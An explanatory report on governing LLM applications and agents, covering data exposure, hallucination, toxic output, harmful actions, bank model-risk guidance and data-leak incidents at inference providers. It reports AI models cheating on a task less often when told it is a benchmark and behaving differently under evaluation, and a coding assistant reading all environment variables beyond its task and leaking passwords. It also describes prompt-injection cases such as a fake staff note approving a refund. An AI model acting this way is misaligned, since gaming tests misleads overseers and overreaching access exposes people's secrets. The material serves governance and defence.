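# Governing AI agents and applications built on large language models: data exposure, false output, toxic output and harmful actions

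## How these applications work and what harm they can do

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies and public bodies now build LLMs into customer service, office software, search and programming. An LLM application is any product or internal tool that sends text to an LLM and uses the output. Many of these applications also look up information, change records in other systems and spend money. An organisation that runs one has to decide what the application may read, what it may do unsupervised and who is responsible for the result. Governance usually means these decisions and the controls that enforce them.

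Most of the controls attach to one particular part of the application, so the parts come first.

### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM on its own takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a likely continuation. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so with each call the application has to send everything the model needs, including the conversation so far. All the text the model receives in one call is its context, and ordinary program code assembles it.

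The text sent to the model usually begins with system instructions, which the organisation writes once and sends with every request. They state what the application is for, what tone to take and what to refuse. The user's message follows. Many applications also add retrieved documents. The code searches a store of company documents for passages related to the message and pastes in the best matches. A common search method turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The model generates its output from all this text, and the code may then show the output to the user, save it or pass it to another program.

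Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, points out that a model does not separate commands from data as a database can. If someone types a command into the name field of a well-built web form, the database stores it as a name. A model receives instructions, messages, documents and results as tokens in one stream. Developers can label the pieces, and model makers can train a model to give system instructions more weight, but nothing enforces the labels. As a result, a model can follow instructions hidden in content it was only supposed to read, which is called prompt injection.

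### What makes an application an agent

A plain LLM application typically runs the model once per message. An agent runs the model in a loop, and the context also describes tools. These are functions the agent may call, for example to query a database, send an email or make a payment. The model can output text for the user or a tool request, which gives the tool's name and input values in a fixed format. The application's code runs the requested function, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when an output contains no tool request or the code reaches its step limit.

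An agent's steps depend on the model's outputs rather than on an order written in advance, so the same email can lead to different steps on different days. A conventional refund program, by contrast, has a path for each case its programmers foresaw. The agent's flexibility makes it useful for messy requests but hard to test exhaustively.

The model requests a payment by producing text, and the organisation's own code either carries out the request or doesn't. The model never accesses the payment system directly, so a deployer can use that code to limit what an agent does.

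### One refund, step by step

In this invented example, an online shop that sells kitchen goods uses an agent to handle refund emails. The agent has four tools, which look up an order, search the shop's policies, issue a refund and send an email. The shop's code allows refunds of up to £100 without review and holds larger ones for staff approval. A customer writes that her kettle, order 20417, arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

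1. The code builds the first context from the system instructions, the descriptions of the four tools and the customer's email. The model outputs a request to look up order 20417.
2. The code queries the order database and adds the result: the customer's name and address, one kettle, £38, delivered nine days ago, no earlier refund. The model now requests a policy search for "faulty item".
3. The search returns a passage which promises a full refund on faulty goods within 30 days of delivery. The model requests a refund of £38 on order 20417.
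4. The code compares £38 with the £100 limit and sends the payment. Had the order been a £240 mixer, the request would have gone into a queue and a person would have looked at it. The payment company confirms the refund, and the code adds the confirmation to the context.
5. The model writes a short apology, says that the money is on its way and requests the email tool. The code sends the email.
6. The model's next output contains no tool request, and the loop ends.

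The shop has run the model five times on one email, and no employee has seen any of it. The agent read a message from a stranger, a customer's personal details and an internal policy. It changed the customer's inbox and the shop's bank balance, and neither change is easy to reverse. An employee becomes involved only above the £100 limit, and nobody checks the replies.

The tools also allow much more than this email required, though this does no harm when everything goes well. The lookup tool accepts any order number, regardless of who is asking, and the refund tool accepts any order and any amount up to the limit.

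### Four kinds of harm

Data exposure means that information reaches a person or system not entitled to it. This can happen without a hacker. Suppose the customer mistypes her order number as 20471. The lookup tool returns the order for any number entered, so the agent receives a stranger's order and writes back to confirm the stranger's name, address and purchase.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a customer asks a shop's AI agent whether he can return a working toaster he no longer wants, seven weeks after delivery. The shop's policy allows returns for 30 days. The agent replies that the limit is 60 days, a figure that appears nowhere in the shop's documents, and the customer now has this in writing.

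Toxic output is abusive, hateful, sexual or dangerous content that the application should not produce. For example, a customer who is furious about a late parcel sends an email full of insults about the courier's nationality. The agent, instructed to show sympathy, agrees with the customer and repeats a slur in a reply sent under the shop's name.

The last kind is harmful action, where the agent uses a tool in a way that does damage. Suppose the payment company's system is slow, and the refund tool returns an error after the refund has gone through. The agent calls the tool again. Each refund is for £38, which is under the limit, so neither is blocked and the shop pays twice.

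These categories sort failures by the damage they do rather than by cause, so prompt injection or a badly written instruction can lead to any of the four. One failure can also belong to two categories. If the agent invents the 60-day rule and then refunds the toaster because of it, a hallucination has led to a harmful action, and the shop has both given wrong information and lost money.

### How the published lists divide the risks

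Security teams and auditors usually start from published lists rather than four plain categories. Three of these lists matter most for an application like the refund agent.

The Generative AI Profile (2024), a voluntary companion to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines twelve risks, from help with chemical and biological weapons to the environmental impact of computing. It clearly covers data exposure, false output and toxic output. NIST calls hallucination "confabulation" and notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. Its definition also includes output that contradicts the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. The profile has no entry for harmful actions. It does describe false output that leads to bad decisions, but in its example a doctor reads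 a confabulated summary of a patient's records and then makes the wrong diagnosis. The refund agent often acts on its output without a person reading it first.

The other two lists come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. Its lists have no legal force, but Respan observes that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. OWASP (2026) released the newest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. A month later, it announced that it had taken on a donated Agent Control Standard for enforcing limits while agents run. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications dates from December 2025 and draws on the work of more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025).

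Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP's LLM list covers models used as components inside an application, while its agentic list covers models that act, with tools, memory and later consequences. The refund agent fits both descriptions, and OWASP advises reading the two lists together.

The entries fall roughly under the four harms as follows, based on the damage they describe. Each number is the entry's place on its list.

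| Harm | NIST profile | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | OWASP agentic list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Data Privacy | Sensitive Information Disclosure (2), Hidden Context Exposure (8), Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (9) | Agent Goal Hijack (1), Identity and Privilege Abuse (3) |
| Hallucination | Confabulation | Misinformation (7) | No entry of its own |
| Toxic output | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |
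| Harmful action | No entry of its own | Excessive Agency (3) | Tool Misuse (2), Unexpected Code Execution (5), Cascading Failures (8), Rogue Agents (10) |

The OWASP entries fit these four harms only loosely. Several, such as Prompt Injection, Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning, name an entry point for an attack and could lead to any of the four. Agent Goal Hijack is another, but it is listed under data exposure because *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates it with EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. Unbounded Consumption, sixth on the LLM list, concerns the bill for running the model, which an attacker can drive up at almost no cost. Ten thousand very long emails would raise the shop's bill, but that harm falls outside the four.

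The Excessive Agency entry fits the refund agent best. It covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever the cause of that output. Respan reports three root causes: a tool that can do more than the job needs, a login with more permissions than the job needs, and high-impact actions that nobody confirms. The shop's agent has all three, at least to a small degree.

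### What the incident data changed

OWASP ranked every earlier edition of the LLM list by a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, it gave the vote three quarters of the weight and recorded incidents one quarter. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the team had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

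Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, and both the vote and the record supported the move. Unbounded Consumption rose the most, from tenth to sixth. Improper Output Handling, which covers code that passes model output to another program without checking it, fell from fifth to last, although OWASP had widened its scope. Anyone who filed controls under the old numbers now has some relabeling to do, because LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded Consumption in this one.

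The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the record. It ended up seventh. Prompt injection ranked higher in the vote than in the record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on raw counts, yet it still came first. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rarer than practitioners fear, and an incident database can't show which explanation is correct. The better argument for taking injection seriously is that the model has no enforced boundary between instructions and the rest of its input.

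The final order also can't be a plain weighted average of ranks. An entry that ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower on incidents would average at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive Information Disclosure, which ranked about second on both, would average about 2 and come first. It didn't, so the scoring must use something finer than rank, perhaps the margins in the vote. Deployers should read the list as informed opinion partly checked against recorded incidents, and shouldn't treat an entry's rank as an estimate of how often the problem occurs.

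### What a security list leaves out

Security lists developed around attackers and vulnerabilities, so neither OWASP list has an entry for toxic output. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the LLM list describes harmful content as one possible result of prompt injection, in which input pushes the model off its intended behaviour. But the customer who ranted about the courier wasn't attacking anything, and the agent's reply exploited no flaw that a vulnerability database would record. The AI-harm database may well hold similar cases, but none of the ten headings covers them.

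OWASP also has no entry for unequal treatment, which would occur if the refund agent accepted claims more readily from customers who write fluent English. NIST covers it under Harmful Bias or Homogenization, which includes differences in performance between languages and between groups of people.

OWASP also covers risks that need no attacker, including Misinformation and Excessive Agency. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the Rogue Agents entry as covering misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Auth0, which sells login and identity software, defines the same entry more narrowly, as *compromised* agents that depart from their intended scope. A shop using Auth0's definition would look for an intruder when its agent paid twice. A deployer who wants to cover all four harms needs the NIST profile for toxic output, the OWASP lists for harmful action, and some judgement about cases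 that neither clearly covers.

### Who can see what, and who can change it

The provider makes the model, and the deployer puts it to use and is responsible for that use. In the example, the shop is the deployer. It most likely rents the model from a provider, sending each context over the internet and receiving the output.

The provider knows what it trained the model on and can retrain it, change which requests the model refuses, and filter its inputs and outputs. It may see the shop's traffic, depending on the contract. It sees only the parts of the order database that the shop sends, and cannot know that £38 was the right amount or that the shop had already paid it.

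The shop, by contrast, can read every context and every tool request if it keeps logs. It writes the system instructions, picks the documents, decides which tools exist and what each login can reach, and sets the £100 limit. It can also decide how much control each use needs, usually by assigning it to a risk tier. But it can't inspect the training data of a model it only rents, or retrain that model. NIST treats this as a separate risk, called Value Chain and Component Integration, which covers upstream components that nobody can properly trace and poor vetting of suppliers. A shop that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines can retrain it, but usually still can't see the original training data. Respan notes that a model's published documentation describes where the model came from but doesn't guarantee it.

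The shop has the most control over data exposure and harmful actions, because these depend on what the agent can reach. It has less control over hallucination and toxic output, which start in the model, though it can still check the text before sending it. The shop also can't count on keeping the same model, because providers retire old versions. After a switch, the agent may behave differently even with the same instructions and tools.

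## Why governance of conventional models does not cover them

Many organisations already govern conventional statistical models, which turn fixed inputs into an estimate. A bank that uses one to score loan applicants, for example, has procedures for checking the estimates. A company that starts using agents may well try to apply the same procedures to them. US bank regulators have developed these procedures the furthest, so their guidance is a fair test of how well they work for agents. The guidance doesn't bind companies outside banking, but they could use it too.

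### How banks check a credit-scoring model

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that underestimated how much losses would move together under stress. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is less prescriptive but keeps the main components.

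SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A credit-scoring model easily fits this definition because it takes an applicant's income, debts and missed payments and returns the probability of default within, say, a year. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

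| Component | What the guidance describes | Example for a credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Reviewers assess the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests | A reviewer checks that more missed payments raise the estimated risk |
| Outcomes analysis | Staff compare outputs with what later happened | Staff compare predicted defaults with actual ones |
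| Ongoing monitoring | Staff check that the model still works as products, clients and markets change | Staff notice that a new website brings in applicants with short credit histories |
| Effective challenge | Objective experts criticise the model and have the standing to get it changed | A team that did not build the model can hold up its launch |
| Model inventory | The bank keeps information on every model in development or use | The entry gives the model's owner, purpose, version and known limits |
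| Vendor validation | The bank checks models it buys, even if the vendor withholds code or data | The bank runs a purchased score on its own past borrowers |

Outcomes analysis is the clearest example of why conventional governance suits a credit score. If the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, it predicts 400 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, chance would typically move the count by about 20 either way (the standard deviation, √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96)). A count of 520 would be about six standard deviations too high, and the bank would have good reason to adjust the model. Real defaults cluster because a recession hits many borrowers at once, so a real bank would allow a wider margin, but it would still compare the predicted number of defaults with the actual number.

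### What the regulators changed in 2026

According to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year and to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The revised version, SR 26-2, sets no review schedule and doesn't explicitly require such plans. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2 will matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

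Footnote 3 of the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a neural network that flags card fraud, but not a chatbot. The footnote adds that a bank's existing risk management should still guide the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

The exclusion changes banks' obligations little, because SR 26-2 also states that ignoring it will not bring supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Banks mainly lost a template for governing generative AI. The American Banker piece accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing their use, but it objects that the agencies took away one framework without supplying another.

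In the bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, more than seven months later, they do not seem to have issued it.

### Where the refund agent stops fitting

A bank that ran the refund agent would have trouble applying the definition even without footnote 3. An LLM computes a probability for every possible next token, but the application uses the resulting text and tool requests. The £38 in the kettle case is copied from the order record, not estimated. The definition leaves out fixed rules such as the £100 limit. The search that matches emails to policy passages might count as a model, but the part that reads strangers' emails and requests payments would not.

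Suppose the bank went ahead anyway. Under the guidance, development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, and any use beyond that purpose adds risk. A lender can state the purpose of a credit score in one sentence, and the application form limits the model to that purpose. The provider of the shop's LLM didn't train it for any particular job. The shop's instructions narrow the job to refunds, but a customer can still ask whether a kettle with a cracked lid is safe to use, and the agent may well answer. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion piece, says the boundary between appropriate and inappropriate use "is not fixed".

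This also makes it hard to judge how much is at stake. The guidance scales the checks to a model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on it). A bank can measure exposure by the size of a loan portfolio. The shop can estimate its exposure on refunds by multiplying £100 by the number it expects to pay, but it has no similar figure for bad safety advice about a kettle.

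The shop can still carry out part of a conceptual soundness review. It can't inspect the training data of a rented model, but SR 26-2 accepts comparison with other models where a review of the theory is impractical, so the shop could run two providers' models on last year's emails and compare the results. It can also review everything it built itself for design faults, such as the lookup tool's failure to check who is asking.

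Outcomes analysis works much less well, because some outputs have no single right answer. Staff can check afterwards whether a refund followed the policy, so payments have something close to a right answer, but hundreds of different emails could acceptably accompany the payment. A person or another model has to judge each email against written criteria on which two careful people may disagree. Later events may not show whether the email was correct either. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but a customer who believes an invented returns rule may never contact the shop again.

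An LLM application can also give different answers to the same input, whereas a conventional credit-scoring model returns the same score every time. The LLM application usually picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same email can get a correct reply on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Developers can turn most of this randomness off, though small differences often remain. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the agent will handle the same email correctly next time. If the agent mishandles a particular email 1% of the time, 100 test runs will miss the fault with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The shop would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate for that one email is below 1%.

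Ongoing monitoring is normally meant to detect changes in the conditions around a model, but the vendor of a rented LLM can also change the model itself. The second American Banker piece reports that vendors update the leading models continuously, and it calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for such tools. That is too strong for a deployer who can choose a dated version, since many providers keep one unchanged until they retire it. The deployer can test that version properly, but has to repeat the work each time a version is retired.

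The guidance does not cover prompt injection. It lists the quality of inputs among the sources of model risk, and for a credit score that mostly means missing, outdated or false data. An applicant who lies about income gets a better score than he deserves, but the lie can't make the model do anything except produce a score. An email with a fake staff note approving a second refund could cause an agent to issue the payment, and the email would pass the usual data checks because it is written in ordinary English.

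The last difference is how soon output can cause harm. SR 26-2 describes model risk as harm that may come from "decisions made based on model output", which places a decision between the output and the harm. Many lenders have automated loan approvals for years, but a score can lead only to results the lender set in advance, such as approval, refusal or referral to a person. The refund agent chooses the order, the amount and the wording, and the shop's code pays the refund before anyone reads the agent's output. A monthly monitoring report would record a double refund weeks after it was paid.

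### Tests that a model may recognise

A credit-scoring model applies the same formula to new applications and ten-year-old ones, so it can't behave differently in a back-test. An LLM's output depends on everything in its context, which in a test often includes signs that the situation is artificial, so the LLM may behave differently in real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, described the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

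A model can raise that question and still behave as it would have otherwise, so the 96% doesn't show how far the results were off. Anthropic's own audit of the same model comes a little closer to measuring that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour.

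Two experiments did measure behaviour, and their results suggest different conclusions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

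*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

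So a test can make a model look better than it is, as with Fable 5.2, or worse, as with OpenAI's models, and a deployer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. None of these researchers tested refund emails, and the effect may be smaller in such routine work. Precautions take little effort, though. The shop can build its tests from real past emails, with the personal details changed, and avoid a customer called Test User with order number 00001. It can then compare the results with a sample of live cases from its logs. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test and live behavior for its own models.

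### Whether agents need rules of their own

Model governance fits these systems badly, but many bankers and regulators doubt that AI needs a separate set of rules, and they have a good case. An organisation already has rules for each kind of damage the refund agent can do. Privacy and security rules cover sending a stranger's address to a customer. Paying a refund twice is an operational failure, and a provider that changes its model without warning is a vendor risk. Each of these areas has staff who know the law and have handled such failures before.

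Two of the refund agent's failures also occur in ordinary software, which can show an order to anyone who types its number or pay twice after a slow response. Programmers have long had fixes for both. A separate AI regime would have a second team asking the same questions about the same payment system. It would also invite arguments about which programs count as AI, even though the damage is the same either way.

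The OCC takes roughly this position. In the framework it gave examiners in November, the OCC (2026) added considerations specific to AI but told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Citing Reuters, PYMNTS reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations (*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026).

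The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House science office that the existing guidance on model risk and outside suppliers should apply to banks' AI. It wanted regulators to clarify how, because supervisors were interpreting the guidance inconsistently. Six months later, the agencies instead removed generative AI from the model-risk guidance, which ended the debate over how SR 11-7 applied to chatbots.

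Critics answer that general rules leave too much open. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The first American Banker piece describes processes in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, but responsibility is much less clear when a mistake passes through four agents.

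Ordinary supervision may also miss some faults in AI agents. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) told examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. That is a defensible priority for a bank regulator, but an agent that sends a few dozen customers' addresses to the wrong people costs a large bank almost nothing, and the early signs of such a fault tend to be problems of process and documentation, such as missing logs and untested changes.

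The case against a separate regime is stronger on responsibility, because existing rules already require the shop to protect addresses and pay the right amount, and a second rulebook would add little. Existing rules give much less guidance on testing methods. A privacy rule forbids the shop to reveal a stranger's order, but it doesn't cover how to test a system that may do so in one of every thousand replies, or how to repeat the test after the provider replaces the model. The existing rules therefore need additions, and the OCC's framework is an attempt to supply some.

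### What carries over

Effective challenge needs almost no change. Someone who didn't build the refund agent, and who can delay its launch, should try to make it fail. In a small shop this might be the person who does the accounts. The reviewer needs the same independence and standing as a reviewer of conventional models, but different skills from those of a credit-risk analyst, such as writing deceptive emails to test the agent.

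The model inventory is also still useful, but its entries need more detail. A version number is enough to identify a credit-scoring model, whereas the refund agent's behaviour depends on the provider's model version, the system instructions, the policy documents, the four tools and the £100 limit. If the inventory records only "customer service AI", nobody can tell which combination the shop tested. The first American Banker piece also recommends that banks list browser extensions and personal AI accounts on work devices, which an inventory of approved models would miss.

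The shop can validate the provider's model only by reading the documentation, testing the model on the shop's own cases and continuing to check it in use. The shop would also be wise to keep a contingency plan, although SR 26-2 no longer explicitly requires one, because an outage at the provider would leave refund emails unanswered until staff took over.

The most useful part of SR 26-2 for governing an agent may be its exception for when a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, for example because of an urgent business need. The guidance describes paying closer attention to the model's limitations, telling the people affected about them, and either restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A credit score needs these measures only until its validation is complete. Nobody can finish validating the refund agent, so the shop will need the restrictions and monitoring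 for as long as the agent runs.

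## How data gets out

In the kettle example, the shop sent a customer's name and address to its model provider four times, once for each run of the model after the order lookup. This put copies on another company's machines, where the shop can't see what happens to them. It was not a data exposure, because the provider was entitled to the text.

Data can also leave by several other routes, some of which need neither an agent nor an attacker.

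### Staff who paste data into outside services

Suppose a shop employee wants to sort 300 customer complaints by subject and pastes the spreadsheet into a free chatbot, using a personal account. The customers' names, addresses and order histories go to the chatbot's provider, which may store the conversation and, depending on the account's terms, train on it. The shop has no contract with this provider and no record of what data the employee sent.

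In 2023, employees of both Samsung and Amazon accidentally leaked company information through ChatGPT, as Colwell recounts in a history of attacks on the AI supply chain. Security teams call the use of unapproved AI tools shadow AI. According to Darktrace's *5 ways ai is changing traditional security models according to modern cisos*, 76% of organisations consider it a problem. That figure measures concern rather than leaks, and it comes from a company that sells security products.

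An employer can block the best-known chatbots, but UpGuard, another security vendor, warns that employees then find workarounds, which is plausible because most of them have a phone. Some governments instead set rules by type of data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes two examples. Taiwan's Executive Yuan bars its staff from giving generative AI personal or confidential information, but lets them use closed models on its own premises, depending on how the information is classified. In a July 2026 guide, Hong Kong tells officials not to enter personal or classified data into external AI platforms. Such a rule would forbid entering the complaints spreadsheet. The employee would still have 300 complaints to sort, so the rule will probably work better if the shop also offers an approved tool.

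### Providers, resellers and their suppliers

Even an approved application may send its prompts through several companies. A business might use a router such as OpenRouter to switch easily between models. The router passes each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models, and some of those forward it again. Encryption protects the text as it travels between companies, but each company that handles the request can read all of it.

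Many providers offer zero data retention, a setting under which they don't routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. Customers usually have to trust that providers do this, but in 2026 the security company Dragos found a way to test it.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained its own web links and login credentials. Some of the credentials were working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts that recorded every login attempt. Because each key appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

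| Who obtained data from the prompts | How | What Dragos observed |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers inside three hosting providers | They copied customers' requests | In the largest breach they took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, and tried some keys within hours |
| Sellers on an inference marketplace | They offered the lowest prices and logged the requests | One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand |
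| A Chinese AI lab | Its systems opened links found in prompts | They opened links from more than half the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no collection or no retention |

The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers processed them alongside the bait. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that some keys stolen in the largest breach came from requests the provider had rejected before a model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker copied traffic as it arrived. If so, no retention setting could have protected those requests, because these settings only control what the provider keeps afterwards. In the other two breaches, some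 stolen requests carried the zero-retention flag.

Customers may not know which companies handle their prompts. One planted key reached the marketplace through a router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling anyone. The router's operator has told Dragos that this has stopped. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes, partly by sending slightly malformed requests and reading the error messages, and found that several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

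The findings about the Chinese lab are harder to interpret. An automatic scanner can open a link without anyone reading the prompt around it. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the secret link in it to a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link and concluded that the poster had a stored copy of the full prompt, but a stored list of links would explain the post just as well.

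Dragos did not name the lab. On 24 November the Chinese developer MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's announcement about the research. It said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention requests, stored the links in logs and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax said it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the opened links. Even by that account, MiniMax kept part of what customers had asked providers not to keep, and a private link can give access to a document.

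The study is strong evidence that these leaks happened but only weak evidence of how common they are. A thief who reads customers' addresses without touching the bait goes undetected, so a provider with no alarms may still have leaked data.

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models) and notified customers who might be affected. It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. KBY Technologies points out that neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers breached.

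Another incident disclosed in November shows why retention settings solve only part of the problem. Together AI's *Security event* told customers that prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that the company had kept prompt samples in a private repository for software testing. One of its coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code, and an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. The published credential would not have exposed any prompts if the company had not stored the samples.

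At NEAR AI (2026), an intruder gained control of a server that was running models and could have seen requests as the server processed them, including requests in a confidential mode. Deleting prompts after processing would not have protected any requests the intruder saw during processing. The company found no sign that anyone had accessed stored Private Chat conversations.

Customers may never have heard of the company that leaks their data. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a breach at Fireworks AI that exposed some chats from Notion, a note-taking and office application. Those users had typed their questions into Notion, and someone who writes to the shop about a kettle is in much the same position.

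Routers collect credentials as well as prompts. In an editorial about an attack on LiteLLM, a popular routing program, SQLServerCentral warns against passing model, cloud and database credentials through a single intermediary. An attacker who breaks into that intermediary may get all of them.

### Text that a model repeats from its training

A model can reproduce some passages from its training documents word for word, particularly passages that occurred many times, even though it doesn't store the documents as files. If a prompt begins such a passage, the model may complete it. Private data in the training set can therefore reach anyone who uses the model.

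The shop could cause this in two ways. It could accept terms that let its provider train on its prompts, or it could train a model further on its own past emails, perhaps to copy the tone of its best staff. Training on the emails is risky because they contain customers' addresses and complaints. Once the model has been trained on these details, the shop can't restrict who sees them or reliably delete them. To remove them, it would usually have to discard the trained model and start again.

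Letting an application search company documents is often better than training the model on them, because the documents stay outside the model and the company can change or remove them. The November incidents at providers all involved prompts in storage or in transit rather than text recalled from training, so a deployer with limited time should probably secure prompts first.

### Search that ignores who is asking

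Suppose the shop adds an assistant for employees and lets it search the shared drive. The search program logs in with an account that can read everything, splits the files into passages and stores them in an index. A warehouse worker asks what the shop pays for overtime in December. The best match is a passage from the payroll file, which the worker can't open, and the model includes a colleague's salary from it in the answer.

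The drive's permissions were correct, but the index didn't copy them. Search can also turn up material that was open to everyone but that nobody had noticed. Datadog warns that these systems can reveal overlooked secrets, such as a password somebody left in old instructions.

Permission-aware search fixes the first problem. The index records who may read each passage, and the code removes passages the user may not read before the model receives anything. Telling the model to keep salaries private is much weaker, because the salaries are already in its context and it may still repeat them.

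The method relies on accurate permissions. If the shop restricts a folder on Tuesday and the index updates on Friday, the old permissions apply for three more days. An employee may also save a summary of restricted files in an open folder, and the search will treat it as open. The code also has to identify who is asking. Employees log in, but the refund agent identifies customers only by email address, which senders can forge. The shop could at least require the address to match the one on the order, and reply only to that address. This check would have stopped the agent from sending a stranger's details to the customer who mistyped her order number.

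### Agents that read more than the task needs

An agent with access to a whole computer or network may find data that nobody meant to give it, unlike a search program, which returns passages from a store that somebody chose to index.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables. These settings, which programs share, often include passwords. Across ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed live passwords and access tokens for a human-resources system. Past warnings made no difference; a correction in one session has no effect on the next unless the application saves it and sends it again.

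The assistant admitted the leak, but a model can write a false confession, so a log of the files it opened would be better evidence. The risk exists even if the confession is false, because whatever an assistant reads enters its context. If a provider runs the model, any passwords in that context go to the provider, even when the assistant never shows them to anyone.

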